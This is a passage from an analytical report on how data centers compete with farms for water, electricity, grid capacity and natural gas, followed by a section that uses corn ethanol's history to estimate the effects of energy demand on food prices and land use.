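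Construction has already used much more than 11 million gallons. According to the petition, a new well had supplied over 103 million gallons since public meter readings began in April 2026. The state engineer had approved the well as an emergency measure in October 2025, two days after receiving the application and before any public hearing. New Mexico's Supreme Court stopped pumping from the well in August (Lopez (2026), *New Mexico Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter water well drilling*). On September 17 the court unanimously rejected two environmental groups' challenges, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026), and the site could use the groundwater again (Kinsey (2026), *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center*). The Center for Biological Diversity sued the state engineer's office on November 19, arguing that the law requires a hearing before irrigation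 water can go to a building site (*Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026)).

Meanwhile, New Mexico is trying to reduce irrigation in the same basin. Its settlement with Texas over the Rio Grande, which the US Supreme Court approved in 2026, requires it to buy out water users and retire 9,200 acres of irrigated farmland over ten years. Two big irrigation districts, one in each state, had approved the settlement (Davidson, 2025, *Texas v. New Mexico Settlement*). If the retired land uses three acre-feet of water per acre each year, a plausible rate for a desert, the state will save about 27,600 acre-feet a year. Pumping the unused part of Jupiter's water right would offset about 3% of that.

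That is a small share, but the state also has to buy rights in a market where data centers can bid. The state can't retire rights that go to data centers, and a few rich buyers could raise the price of the rest. Owners who want to sell would gain, but growers who want to keep farming with rented or purchased water would pay more.

Local growers disagree about the project. Eddie Estrada has lost many of his 28 pecan trees to the water shortage and has had to deepen his well as the water table drops. Edward Ogaz, who grows 500 acres of chile and heads the state's chile association, believes the developers' promise and wants their investment.

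### Wells on the Ogallala

On the Texas High Plains, a company can use farmers' groundwater without buying their water rights. Thousands of farms sit above the Ogallala Aquifer, and the state's "rule of capture" lets landowners pump the groundwater under their own land even if it lowers a neighbor's well. A company needs a permit from the local groundwater district, but The Texas Tribune reports that the districts must permit wells and can't legally tell landowners to stop pumping.

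Farmers use the vast majority of the Ogallala water used in Texas, and they are depleting the aquifer. Water levels fell by an average of 1.33 feet in a year across 1,347 observation wells, according to the High Plains Water District's *2021 Water Level Measurements* (2021). The water-bearing layer was 54 feet thick on average. At that rate it would be gone in about 40 years, though wells would yield too little to irrigate a field long before then.

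Robert Mace, who directs a water research center in Texas, told the Tribune that a neighbor's well is unlikely to run dry when a data center starts pumping. Instead, he said as an illustration, an aquifer that would have supported irrigation for 30 years might last only 25. To use up the same water in 25 years, total pumping would have to rise by a fifth. In an area with 50,000 acres of irrigated corn, that increase would be about 4.2 billion gallons a year, as much as 94 median data centers or three of the largest use.

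A single data center is a modest addition by comparison, since the median one uses on average about as much water as one ordinary irrigation well running all year. Wells in the Lubbock district's program pump an average of 91 gallons a minute, or 131,000 gallons a day if they run nonstop. Farms in the program have about five wells for each irrigation system.

A large evaporative campus, or a cluster of them, would pump year after year from a source that barely refills, leaving nearby farmers with deeper wells and an earlier end to irrigation. Eric Simpson grows pumpkins and a corn maze near Lubbock, 20 miles from a data center under construction. He already waters sparingly through buried drip lines and is working out how to farm when he can't pump at all. Companies can offset their pumping by buying irrigated land and planting grass, as Google proposes at Hereford. At the Lubbock rate, retiring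 107 acres of corn would offset the median data center's pumping, which protects the aquifer but gives up the corn.

### A license in Aragón

Amazon is expanding its data centers in Aragón, in northeastern Spain, where farmers irrigate corn from the Ebro River and its tributaries. *Big tech's new datacentres will take water from the world's driest areas* (2025), an investigation by SourceMaterial and the Guardian, reported that the proposed sites are licensed to use about 755,720 cubic meters of water a year, enough to irrigate 233 hectares (576 acres) of corn. The Texas rate gives a similar figure, about 480 acres. Amazon had also asked the regional government for 48% more water at its three existing sites, partly because it expected more heat waves.

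Aragón has roughly 400,000 hectares of irrigated land, so the new licenses equal less than 0.1% of it. The conflict is sharper in a drought, because Spanish water law ranks town supplies ahead of irrigation. Irrigation districts in the Ebro basin cut farmers' allocations in 2023. A data center on a town's network could keep its water in a year when nearby farms lose some of theirs.

### Wastewater on the fields of Morrow County

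Data centers can also affect the quality of farm water. In Morrow County, Oregon, the Port of Morrow collects wastewater from food processors and Amazon's data centers and pipes it to farms, which use it to irrigate and fertilize crops. Many household wells in the area exceed the federal limit of 10 milligrams per liter for nitrate, a form of nitrogen that is dangerous to infants, and the county declared an emergency in 2022.

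Farming is the main source of the nitrate. State estimates attribute roughly 70% of the nitrogen that reaches the groundwater to irrigated fields, and livestock and food processing add much of the rest. Oregon had recognized the problem by 1990, long before the data centers arrived. Evaporative cooling concentrates the nitrate already in the water, though it adds almost no nitrogen. If a cooling tower evaporates three quarters of its supply, the nitrate in the remaining quarter is four times as concentrated. Sean Patrick Cooper described this effect in a 2025 investigation for Rolling Stone. Amazon replied that its facilities use and return only a very small fraction of the area's water.

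The concentrated water does little harm if farmers spread it thinly on growing crops, which take up the nitrogen. It does more harm in winter, when nothing is growing and rain washes nitrate down to the aquifer. State regulators fined the port $2.1 million in 2022 for applying too much nitrogen to the fields. In January 2025 the governor temporarily let the port exceed its winter limits, because its storage was nearly full and the food plants might otherwise have had to cut production. Data centers add to the volume that the port must store or spread, but most of the nitrate would remain without them.

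### What dry cooling changes

Dry cooling can eliminate nearly all of a data center's on-site water use. Based on the ranges in COMPASS, a cooling tower evaporates 0.46 to 0.66 gallons for each kilowatt-hour the computers use, while a dry system needs at most 0.01. For a steady computing load of 100 megawatts, dry cooling saves about 490 million gallons a year, enough to irrigate nearly 1,200 acres of corn.

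Part of the saving reappears at the power plant, and how much depends on the extra electricity. Han and colleagues compare two data centers that one company runs in Nevada. The one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6.4% to 10.2% more electricity over the year for the same computing. The COMPASS ranges imply a much bigger penalty, over 40% at their midpoints. Texas power plants consume an average of 0.96 gallons per kilowatt-hour, according to COMPASS. For the 100-megawatt load, that gives:

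| Source of the electricity penalty | Extra electricity (megawatt-hours a year) | Extra water at power plants (million gallons) | Net saving (million gallons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada comparison | 89,000 | 86 | 400 |
| COMPASS midpoints | 460,000 | 440 | 50 |

The Nevada row is probably closer to the result for a new AI campus, because liquid-cooled AI chips tolerate warmer coolant and so need less chilling. If wind or solar farms supplied the extra power, almost all the water saved would be a net saving. Even in the worse case, an irrigator next to the data center would benefit, since the power plant may draw on a different river.

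Cooling without evaporation adds more to a data center's power demand on the hottest afternoons, when irrigation pumps are also running. One company claims that evaporative cooling cuts demand at its Louisiana campuses by 25% to 35%. If so, a site that draws 100 megawatts with evaporative cooling would draw 133 to 154 megawatts without it.

Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, but it may still consume water. The loop reuses the same water to carry heat away from the chips, but the building may then get rid of that heat by evaporating other water. One Indiana data center with a closed loop has reserved 8 million gallons a day for hot weather, and it may not reach full capacity until that supply arrives, which planners expect in 2031. The rest of the new supply in its district, 17 million gallons a day, will go to other users.

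## Grid capacity and what farmers pay for power and fertilizer

US farms spent $5.75 billion on electricity in 2019, and USDA forecasts $8.5 billion for 2026, according to Higgins and Nelson. Data centers probably account for only a small part of that rise, but they have already made power more expensive in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, where customers will keep paying for the increase until at least 2029.

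### How a data center changes a farm's power bill

Where generators compete to sell power, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. That offer often comes from a gas plant, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University review that Google's charity helped fund. A data center that runs day and night makes the operator accept more expensive offers, which raises the price for everyone who buys at the market rate.

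Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plants to commit to being available in a future year. If forecasters expect more data centers, the grid operator has to buy more capacity, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

Utilities recover the cost of new power lines over 20 to 40 years from everyone who uses the grid. A substation that serves only a data center is easier to bill to the data center's owner, as Virginia's utilities do. But if a utility raises the voltage of a line to carry more power, it may also have to rebuild older substations along the line that serve farms and towns.

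A big new customer can lower everyone else's rates where the grid has spare capacity, as the IEA argues. Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so power costs 12 cents a kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds a steady 114 megawatts, or 1 million megawatt-hours a year, and pays $100 million for it. If serving the data center costs the utility $80 million, the other customers cover $1.18 billion and their price falls to 11.8 cents. If serving it costs $160 million, their price rises to 12.6 cents.

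Steady users also cost less to serve per kilowatt-hour. A data center typically uses about 90% of the electricity it would use if it ran at full load all year. An irrigation pump that runs 1,000 hours a year uses 11%, so each kilowatt-hour it buys must cover far more of the cost of poles and wires.

### Why Virginia and Illinois differ

Virginia regulates power plants as well as power lines. Its largest utility, Dominion Energy, owns plants, and the state regulator lets it charge enough to cover operating costs plus an approved return on what it has built. A new plant adds only its own cost to the total, and the regulator decides how much of that each class of customer pays.

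White and colleagues explain that data centers can directly affect energy and capacity prices in Illinois because the state leaves generation to the market. A small shortage can be very expensive because the auction pays old plants the same price as new ones. Northern Illinois belongs to PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. In its July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, for a total of $16.4 billion. At the price from four years earlier, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion.

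Customers in market states benefit from surpluses because prices can fall very low. Virginians are not fully protected from shortages, because Dominion is also in PJM. PJM (2026) says that customers covered by self-supply or contracts don't pay the auction price, but Dominion has to buy whatever its own plants can't supply.

### Studies that find little harm, or a benefit

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) shows that, after inflation, electricity prices fell in 23 US states and rose in 27 between 2019 and 2025. Prices generally rose less or fell more in states where demand grew faster. Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain that utilities were mostly replacing old equipment, which they would have done anyway, and those in states with growing demand could spread the cost over more sales.

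Companies with large power needs look for places where power is already cheap, so we can't conclude from a correlation between states that data centers lowered anyone's bill. The pattern may also be ending. Residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, and average prices rose after adjusting for inflation in Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling. This fits the later rise that Alvarez and colleagues found.

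In *The Load Factor Effect*, Ahern, Alberg and colleagues (2026) estimated how data centers affected customers' bills at one utility, Dominion. They work for the consulting firm E3. CloudHQ, a data center company, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The researchers compared PJM's 2018 forecast of 2023 demand in Dominion's area with its 2023 forecast and attributed the whole difference, 1.6 gigawatts, to data centers. They then subtracted the cost of the gas plants, solar farms and power lines that Dominion would not have needed without that load, and redivided the remaining costs among its customers. They estimated that data centers added about $704 million in annual costs but covered $763 million, and that without them a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid about $2 more.

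The $59 million difference would disappear if serving data centers had cost 8% more than Ahern and colleagues estimated. They took the cost of gas plants from a 2018 source, and equipment has become more expensive since. They also left out any effect on wholesale prices. The result is plausible for 2023 but a poor guide to the effect of another gigawatt of data center demand.

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state's legislative auditor, JLARC, reported that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them. E3 did that analysis too, and its division of costs among customer classes nearly matched Dominion's. But JLARC expected the costs of new plants, new lines and scarcer power to spread to everyone. It estimated that by 2040 data center growth would add $14 to $37 a month to the generation and transmission charges on a typical household's bill, which were $90 a month in 2023.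 The high figure assumes that Virginia builds enough to meet all the expected demand, which JLARC considers very difficult, and the low one assumes that only half of that demand arrives.

JLARC's forecast and the finding by Ahern and colleagues can both be right, because a utility can serve its first data centers cheaply with spare capacity but must build more capacity to serve later ones.

### The capacity auctions

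The best evidence that data centers are already raising power costs comes from Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent market monitor for the grid operator PJM. It estimates that data centers raised the total cost of the capacity auction for the year starting in June 2027 by 65.5%, or $6.5 billion. Over four auctions, they account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total, Utility Dive reports.

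Most of this money pays for capacity to serve data centers that haven't been built but might be running in time to use it. They account for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the auction for 2027–28 (Utility Dive). If they never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

The same demand would have raised prices less if power plants had been built faster. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) argues that investors are holding back from new plants, partly because nobody knows how many data centers will come and partly because PJM keeps considering rule changes. PJM has capped prices since the 2026–27 auction, which would have cost $3.2 billion more without the cap.

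Here is what the auction prices would mean for a farm that needs 50 kilowatts when the grid is at its busiest, if its supplier passed on the full price:

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day | Farm's capacity cost for the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $528 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $4,926 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $6,007 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $6,085 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $5,931 |

The monitor estimates that data centers account for 38% of the 2028 price, or about $2,250 of that farm's cost. Farms whose suppliers own power plants or signed long-term contracts will pay less.

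### How much of the farm bill comes from data centers

Average US electricity prices rose 29% between 2019 and 2025. That alone would have raised farms' electricity spending from $5.75 billion to about $7.4 billion if their power use had stayed the same. The remaining $1.1 billion must come from further price increases in 2026 and from farms using more power. Wyoming ranchers, for example, have been switching from flood irrigation, which needs little or no electricity, to electric pumps and sprinklers that save water, according to WyoFile's *It's going to kill us*.

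Utilities also had other reasons to charge more. They now invest more in distribution (local poles and wires) than in power plants or long-distance lines, mainly to replace old equipment and protect the network against storms. In California, wildfire costs add roughly 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the highest increase JLARC expects from data centers in Virginia by 2040 (equivalent to 3.7 cents). Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) found that, with one exception, data centers had not triggered the rate increases it examined.

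Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up $23.5 billion in a year (Utility Dive). Farms buy about 1.5% of US electricity, assuming they pay around 14 cents a kilowatt-hour. If farms in PJM paid 1.5% of the $23.5 billion increase and data centers caused all of it, data centers would have added about $350 million to farm power bills, an eighth of the national rise in those bills since 2019. This is a rough ceiling, and the true figure is lower because gas prices also rose that year. Counting only the capacity charges that the market monitor attributes to data centers, the figure would be about $110 million a year.

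### Which farms would notice

Electricity is a minor cost for farming as a whole. It makes up 1.7% of total farm expenses, which USDA forecasts at nearly $493 billion in 2026 (Salina Post, *USDA forecasts lower farm income as production costs rise*, 2026). Spending on livestock and poultry purchases is forecast to rise by $5.9 billion this year (USDA Economic Research Service, *Selected U.S. farm production expenses, 2024–26F*), more than twice the increase in electricity spending over seven years. Farm Action warns that data centers and cryptocurrency could raise US electricity costs by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of the mid-Atlantic. Those increases would add 0.1% and 0.4% to the average farm's total expenses.

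Higher power rates would raise costs much more for farmers who pump water from deep wells. Lifting an acre-foot of water by one foot takes about 1.7 kilowatt-hours if the pump and motor turn 60% of the electricity into lift. The table applies this figure to corn that gets 15.3 inches of irrigation, the average in the Texas High Plains measurements. It assumes that farm rates rise by 1.4 to 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the increase JLARC expects for Virginia households.

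| Depth to water (feet) | Electricity per acre (kilowatt-hours) | Added cost per acre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 109 | $2–$4 |
| 150 | 326 | $5–$12 |
| 300 | 653 | $9–$24 |
| 500 | 1,088 | $15–$40 |

At 300 feet, the increase equals 1% to 3% of the revenue from an acre of corn at USDA's forecast price and yield. That could be much of the profit in a year like this one. The table shows how depth matters but is not a forecast for any particular farm, because it leaves out the extra power that sprinklers need for pressure and because Texas has its own grid.

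Dairies use power every day of the year. If a dairy uses about 1,000 kilowatt-hours per cow each year, which is plausible, the same increase would cost $14 to $37 per cow. A 500-cow dairy would pay $7,000 to $18,500 more a year. That is small compared with milk sales of several thousand dollars per cow, but it would come directly out of profit.

Many farms buy their power from customer-owned rural electric cooperatives. Cooperatives in Virginia keep the power they buy for data centers separate from the power they buy for other members. But JLARC warns that a data center could fail to pay a very large bill, leaving the other members to cover it. A big enough unpaid bill could bankrupt the cooperative. Investor-owned utilities can spread such a loss over many more customers.

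### Gas plants and ammonia plants

Natural gas prices affect what farmers pay for both power and fertilizer. Gas plants generate 43% of US electricity, and manufacturers use about 33 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a ton of ammonia.

US data centers used 180 terawatt-hours in 2024, and forecasts for 2028 range from 320 to 600. If gas plants supplied 60% of the increase and burned about 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, data centers would need an extra 1.6 to 4.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The 60% is the share of data center electricity that the IEA expects from gas in 2030. The entire US ammonia industry uses about 1.6 billion cubic feet a day, but the country produces a little over 100 billion, and in 2025 it exported about 15 billion a day as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) projects that growing LNG exports will be what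 exposes American gas prices to foreign markets and conflicts through 2030.

Data centers' demand for gas would add little to a corn grower's fertilizer bill. If every 1% of extra demand raised the gas price by 2%, data centers would raise the price by 3% to 9%, or about 12 to 35 cents per million Btu when gas costs $4. A grower who applies 180 pounds of nitrogen an acre would pay at most $1.30 more an acre, even if ammonia makers passed on the whole increase. They might not be able to, because nitrogen fertilizer is traded worldwide and American producers have to match the import price.

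That world market caused most of the trouble in 2026. The war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Persian Gulf's gas and fertilizer. For major crops, USDA raised its estimates of 2026 fertilizer costs by 9% to 13% and its estimates of "fuel, lube and electricity" costs by 33% to 41% (Farm Policy News' *Farm Production Costs to Hit Record Highs in 2027, USDA Says* (2026)). The second category includes diesel, and fuel caused the biggest revisions, so the increase doesn't show a similar rise in power bills. In a Farm Bureau survey of more than 5,700 farmers, 70% said they couldn't afford all the fertilizer they needed (American Farm Bureau Federation's *Production Costs Expected to Reach New Highs in 2027*).

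*Input costs to hit record high in 2027* (AgriNews, 2026) reports that USDA expects fuel and fertilizer prices to fall in 2027 as traffic through the strait returns to normal. Data centers will be using more gas by then, so a fall in prices would suggest that their demand had little to do with the 2026 spike.

Data centers could have a larger effect on gas users who share their pipelines. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will have ten new gas plants and a capacity of 5 gigawatts when it is finished around 2032, Axios reports. Running at full power all year, it would burn about 0.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day, half as much as all the country's ammonia plants. Louisiana is a center of ammonia production. If pipelines there fill up, local gas could cost more than the national price, and fertilizer makers would be affected first. So far, no ammonia producer appears to have blamed a data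 center for a cut in output.

### Waiting for a connection

The IEA's November 2026 outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the main limits on data center growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

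In the United States, PJM's auction for 2027–28 fell 6,517 megawatts short of the capacity the grid needs for reliable service. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) attributes the shortfall to both data centers and slow equipment supply. In California, data centers have asked for nearly 18 gigawatts, about 40% of the state's peak demand, AgroLatam reports. Texas's grid operator forecasts that peak demand could reach 218 gigawatts by 2031, compared with a record of 87 gigawatts (Oklahoma Farm Report's *Data Centers and Their Implications for Rural Communities*). Such totals overstate what will be built, since developers often request power in several places and then choose one.

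There seems to be no documented American case of a data center delaying a farm's or food processor's grid connection. Most farms need little power and connect to local lines, while the long queues are for very large customers. In Virginia, utilities facing a shortage can delay connecting new large customers until the lines are ready, which protects smaller customers already connected.

Food processors are more exposed to limited grid capacity than farms are. A potato plant or a large cold store may need several megawatts, enough to require a new transformer or substation, and this equipment is already scarce. A supply chain chief at Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, told Axios that 44% of data center leaders report waits of more than four years for utilities. A data center company can pay extra for equipment or build its own gas plant while it waits, but a vegetable packer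 with one harvest a year usually can't.

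## What biofuels did to land use and food prices

This section uses corn ethanol to show what happens to food when an energy industry takes a large share of cropland, because data centers are still too new and too small to show it. Within about a decade, US distillers went from being minor buyers of corn to using a third of the crop. Economists have since measured the effect on grain prices and argued about how much forest and grassland was lost as a result.

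### How ethanol came to use a third of the corn

Congress created the ethanol mandate, officially the Renewable Fuel Standard, in 2005. The law required 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion by 2012. A 2007 law raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026). Refiners and fuel importers comply by handing in credits in proportion to the gasoline and diesel they sell. Each gallon of biofuel carries a credit, and a company that blends more than its share can sell its extra credits.

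Neither law requires the use of corn. The 2007 law sets a total for biofuel and, within it, a minimum for "advanced" fuels, which must cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least half compared with gasoline or diesel. Corn ethanol can count only toward the difference between the two, which rose to 15 billion gallons in 2015 and then stopped growing. Congress expected much of the rest of the total to come from cellulosic fuel, made from grass, wood and crop waste, but very little was produced. The law called for a billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2013, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the program, cut that year's requirement to 800,000 gallons.

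For the 2025–26 marketing year, USDA expected distillers to use 5.6 billion bushels of corn from a crop of 16.75 billion, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Reports Summary* (2025). That is a third of the harvest, or a little under a quarter after subtracting what returns as animal feed. At about 2.9 gallons a bushel, this corn makes roughly 16 billion gallons of ethanol. American drivers use about 14 billion, and producers export most of the rest.

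Other factors besides the mandate also increased demand for US corn ethanol. In 2006 refiners stopped using MTBE, a gasoline additive that had polluted groundwater, and needed ethanol to replace the octane it had supplied. Oil was expensive, Congress subsidized ethanol, and a tariff kept most Brazilian ethanol out. Estimates of the mandate's effects still differ, mainly because they assume different amounts of corn would have gone into fuel without it.

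### The price rise of 2007 and 2008

Corn rose from about $2 a bushel to almost $8 between 2006 and 2008, and wheat, rice and soybeans rose by similar amounts (Roberts and Schlenker, 2010, *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*). Hunger spread and riots broke out in several poor countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost his job over food prices.

Ethanol was one of many possible causes of the jump in food prices. Expensive oil raised the cost of diesel and fertilizer, but it also made ethanol more profitable, so some of oil's effect on grain prices came through distilleries' demand for grain. A long drought in Australia cut the wheat supply. The dollar was falling, which raises the dollar price of goods traded worldwide. People in China were eating far more meat, but their consumption had been rising for decades and can't easily explain a price jump within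 two years.

Export bans matter most for rice. Vietnam and India restricted their exports, and traders heard talk of a rice exporters' cartel led by Thailand. Hardly anyone makes fuel from rice, so ethanol could have raised its price only indirectly, by pushing up the price of other grains.

Grain stocks were low throughout, which amplified the effect of every other cause. A bad harvest moves the price only a little when there is plenty of grain in storage to draw on, but when stocks are nearly empty, buyers have to bid against each other for what is left. The fall in stocks is also the best argument against blaming speculators. Roberts and Schlenker point out that a bubble should have made inventories grow as traders held grain back.

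Food prices collapsed in the autumn of 2008, when the world went into recession, while American ethanol production kept growing. Ethanol therefore can't have been the main cause of the peak, although it could still have kept prices higher than they would have been without it. Measuring that effect requires a way to estimate how much prices rise when a given amount of grain is diverted to ethanol.

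### From diverted grain to a price

Suppose fuel takes *d* percent of the world's grain and the price rises by *p* percent. Farmers respond by growing more, and the increase is *p* times the supply elasticity, *s*. People and livestock eat less, by *p* times the size of the demand elasticity, *e*. The price stops rising once the extra harvest and the reduced eating together make up for the missing grain:

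*s* × *p* + *e* × *p* = *d*, so *p* = *d* / (*s* + *e*)

Roberts and Schlenker calculated *d* from the roughly 11 billion gallons that refiners had to blend in 2009. Producing that much takes 4.23 billion bushels of corn at 2.6 gallons a bushel, or a third of the 2007 US crop. That corn contains about 5% of the calories the world harvested as corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, which together provide about 75% of the calories in world food production.

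The elasticities are harder to estimate. Prices and harvests affect each other, so a simple comparison can't separate farmers' behavior from buyers'. Roberts and Schlenker used the weather to separate them. A drought raises the price for reasons unrelated to demand, so the drop in consumption that follows shows how buyers respond to price. The drought also depletes stocks, which raises the price that farmers expect for next year's crop before they plant it, and what they then grow shows how they respond. Using records that began in 1961, Roberts and Schlenker found a supply elasticity between 0.08 and 0.13 and a demand elasticity between −0.05 and −0.08.

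Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, later settled on 0.11 and −0.05. With those values:

5 / (0.11 + 0.05) = 31%

Farmers replace 3.4 of the missing 5 percentage points of supply by growing more, and people and animals consume 1.6 points less. If a third of the calories return to the food system as distillers grains, only 3.3% of supply is lost and the price rises by 21%. The journal version of the original study, Roberts and Schlenker (2013), estimates this increase at 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 35%.

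The estimated price rise is sensitive to the elasticities of supply and demand because both are small and in the denominator. Without the weather method, Roberts and Schlenker got elasticities of only 0.016 and −0.017, which would put the price rise at about 150%. The weather method is more convincing, partly because its estimate stays near 30% when they change the crops' weights, the time trend or the planting-season prices. The estimate varies more when they use only temperature and rainfall records, which predict harvests poorly outside the United States.

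A price rise of 20% to 30% is between a fifteenth and a fifth of a near quadrupling, depending on whether one adds the causes together or multiplies them, but it is still large. In the 30% case, world consumption of the four crops falls by 1.5%, enough to give about 106 million people 2,000 calories a day for a year, though livestock would have eaten much of it. Consumers lose $155 billion a year. Farmers gain most of that, so the main effect is to move money from countries that import food, as most developing countries do, to countries that export it. The effect on US grocery prices was slight because grain is a small part of what shoppers pay for. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that ethanol had caused 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points of a 5.1% rise in food prices over one year.

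The formula describes a market that has had time to adjust. Within a single season, farmers can't grow more, so *s* is close to zero. If grain stores are also empty, losing 5% of supply would raise the price by 5 / 0.05, or 100%. From 2005, traders could see the ethanol boom coming, which should have softened the shock. But Roberts and Tran (2012) found that the mandate may have made the first price spike worse while the market was adjusting.

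### Why the estimates differ

Roberts and Tran also produced a lower estimate, attributing 11% to 30% of the rise in food prices between 2005 and 2011 to the mandate. These figures are shares of the increase, but FAO's food price index roughly doubled over those years, so the mandate would have raised prices by something like 11% to 30% of their 2005 level. The top of that range matches Roberts and Schlenker's result before accounting for feed recycling, and the bottom is about half their result after doing so.

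Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) give a higher estimate in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*. They compared actual prices with a scenario in which ethanol production stayed at the level the 2005 law required. They estimated that the 2007 expansion added 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year and raised the price of corn by 31%, soybeans by 19% and wheat by 20%.

After subtracting the corn that returns as animal feed, those 5.5 billion gallons used 1.3 billion bushels, less than half as much as in Roberts and Schlenker's calculation. By their formula, prices would rise only about 10% for that amount. Part of the gap arises because Lark and colleagues followed each crop separately, while Roberts and Schlenker averaged four crops on a world market. Corn should rise more than the average when distillers buy only corn. Lark and colleagues also used prices from 2006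 to 2010, when stocks were often low, although they report that the long-run effect was similar. Their 95% interval for corn, 5% to 70%, is wide enough to cover most of the difference.

The EPA reached a much milder conclusion about the mandate in *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025), its third report to Congress on the subject. It found that the program had only a "modest" positive effect on how much biofuel Americans produced and used, and that the industry as a whole had larger effects than the program did. By that account, refiners would have blended much of the ethanol without the mandate. Lark and colleagues estimate that each extra billion gallons of ethanol raises the corn price by 5.6%. If the mandate added only a billion gallons to what the market wanted, it raised the price by about that much, and oil prices and the need for octane were responsible for the rest of ethanol's effect.

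The EPA's estimate is the relevant one for deciding whether to repeal the mandate, because repeal would not close the distilleries. For judging how an energy industry can affect food prices, the total amount of grain it uses matters more than why it uses it. Most of the evidence suggests that the biofuel industry raised staple crop prices by 20% or more while using about 5% of the world's supply.

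### Land cleared somewhere else

In the formula, extra production replaces most of the grain diverted to ethanol, and that production takes land. Roberts and Schlenker found that farmers responded to higher prices almost entirely by planting more acres rather than by raising yields. They predicted that farmers would plant about 30 million more acres worldwide, a 2% increase, if none of the ethanol corn is recycled as feed, or about 20 million if a third is. The corn used for the ethanol had occupied about 28 million acres.

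Much of the new cropland may be in another country. When American corn goes to ethanol distilleries, the United States exports less, the world price rises, and farmers in countries such as Brazil plough up pasture to grow crops. Ranchers then clear forest to replace the pasture, so biofuel production causes deforestation even on land that isn't used to produce fuel.

In a well-known 2008 paper in *Science*, Tim Searchinger and colleagues used a model of world agriculture to estimate that diverting corn from 12.8 million hectares (32 million acres) of US cropland would bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation worldwide. With the carbon released from that land included, they estimated, corn ethanol would produce nearly twice the emissions of gasoline over 30 years. Earlier studies had found that ethanol cut emissions by about 20%, because they counted the carbon that corn takes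 from the air but not the carbon released by farming new land.

Michael Wang of Argonne National Laboratory and Zia Haq of the Department of Energy soon objected that Searchinger's scenario assumed about 30 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year, twice the mandate's ceiling, and too little growth in yields. The objection about volume matters less than the one about yields, because Searchinger's main result is per unit of fuel. Roberts and Schlenker's findings support Searchinger on yields. In 2010 Thomas Hertel of Purdue University and colleagues allowed for feed byproducts, lower food consumption and higher yields, and found that new cropland would replace only 28% of the land used for ethanol.

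Nobody can directly observe whether biofuels caused a field in Brazil to be cleared, so all the worldwide figures come from models. Lark and colleagues compare their result with official ones from the EPA, California's fuel regulator and GREET, a model that Argonne maintains. The table adds Searchinger's and Hertel's estimates. By the EPA's figures, gasoline emits about 93 grams per megajoule in total.

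| Estimate | Land counted | Grams of CO₂-equivalent per megajoule of ethanol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searchinger, 2008 | World | 104 |
| Hertel, 2010 | World | 27 |
| EPA, for 2022 | World | 26 |
| California, 2019 | World | 20 |
| GREET, 2020 | World | 7 |
| Lark and colleagues, 2022 | United States only | 39 |

Lark and colleagues' number would be about 30 without the nitrous oxide from extra fertilizer. They used satellite-era land records as well as a model, and estimated that the mandate's expansion added 2.1 million hectares (5.2 million acres) to US cropland between 2008 and 2016. Their figure covers only the United States, so the world total should be higher.

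Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) challenged that study's estimates of land-use change in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*. Two of them, including Wang, work on GREET at Argonne. USDA's chief economist's office also published a critical *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). The EPA compared five models in 2023 and found that their estimates of land-use change "vary significantly," according to the Congressional Research Service.

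All the worldwide estimates include some land clearing, as Searchinger's did, but the later ones are a quarter of his or less. Some of that reduction has a bleak cause. In several models, ethanol's emissions are lower partly because people and livestock eat less when grain costs more, so less land is needed to grow food.

### Land deals in poorer countries

High grain prices and biofuel targets also sent investors looking for land. Before 2008, the world's farmland expanded by less than 4 million hectares a year. *Rising Global Interest in Farmland*, a 2011 World Bank study, found that large deals announced before the end of 2009 covered about 56 million hectares, more than 70% of it in Africa. About a fifth of the projects were for biofuels and 37% were for food crops.

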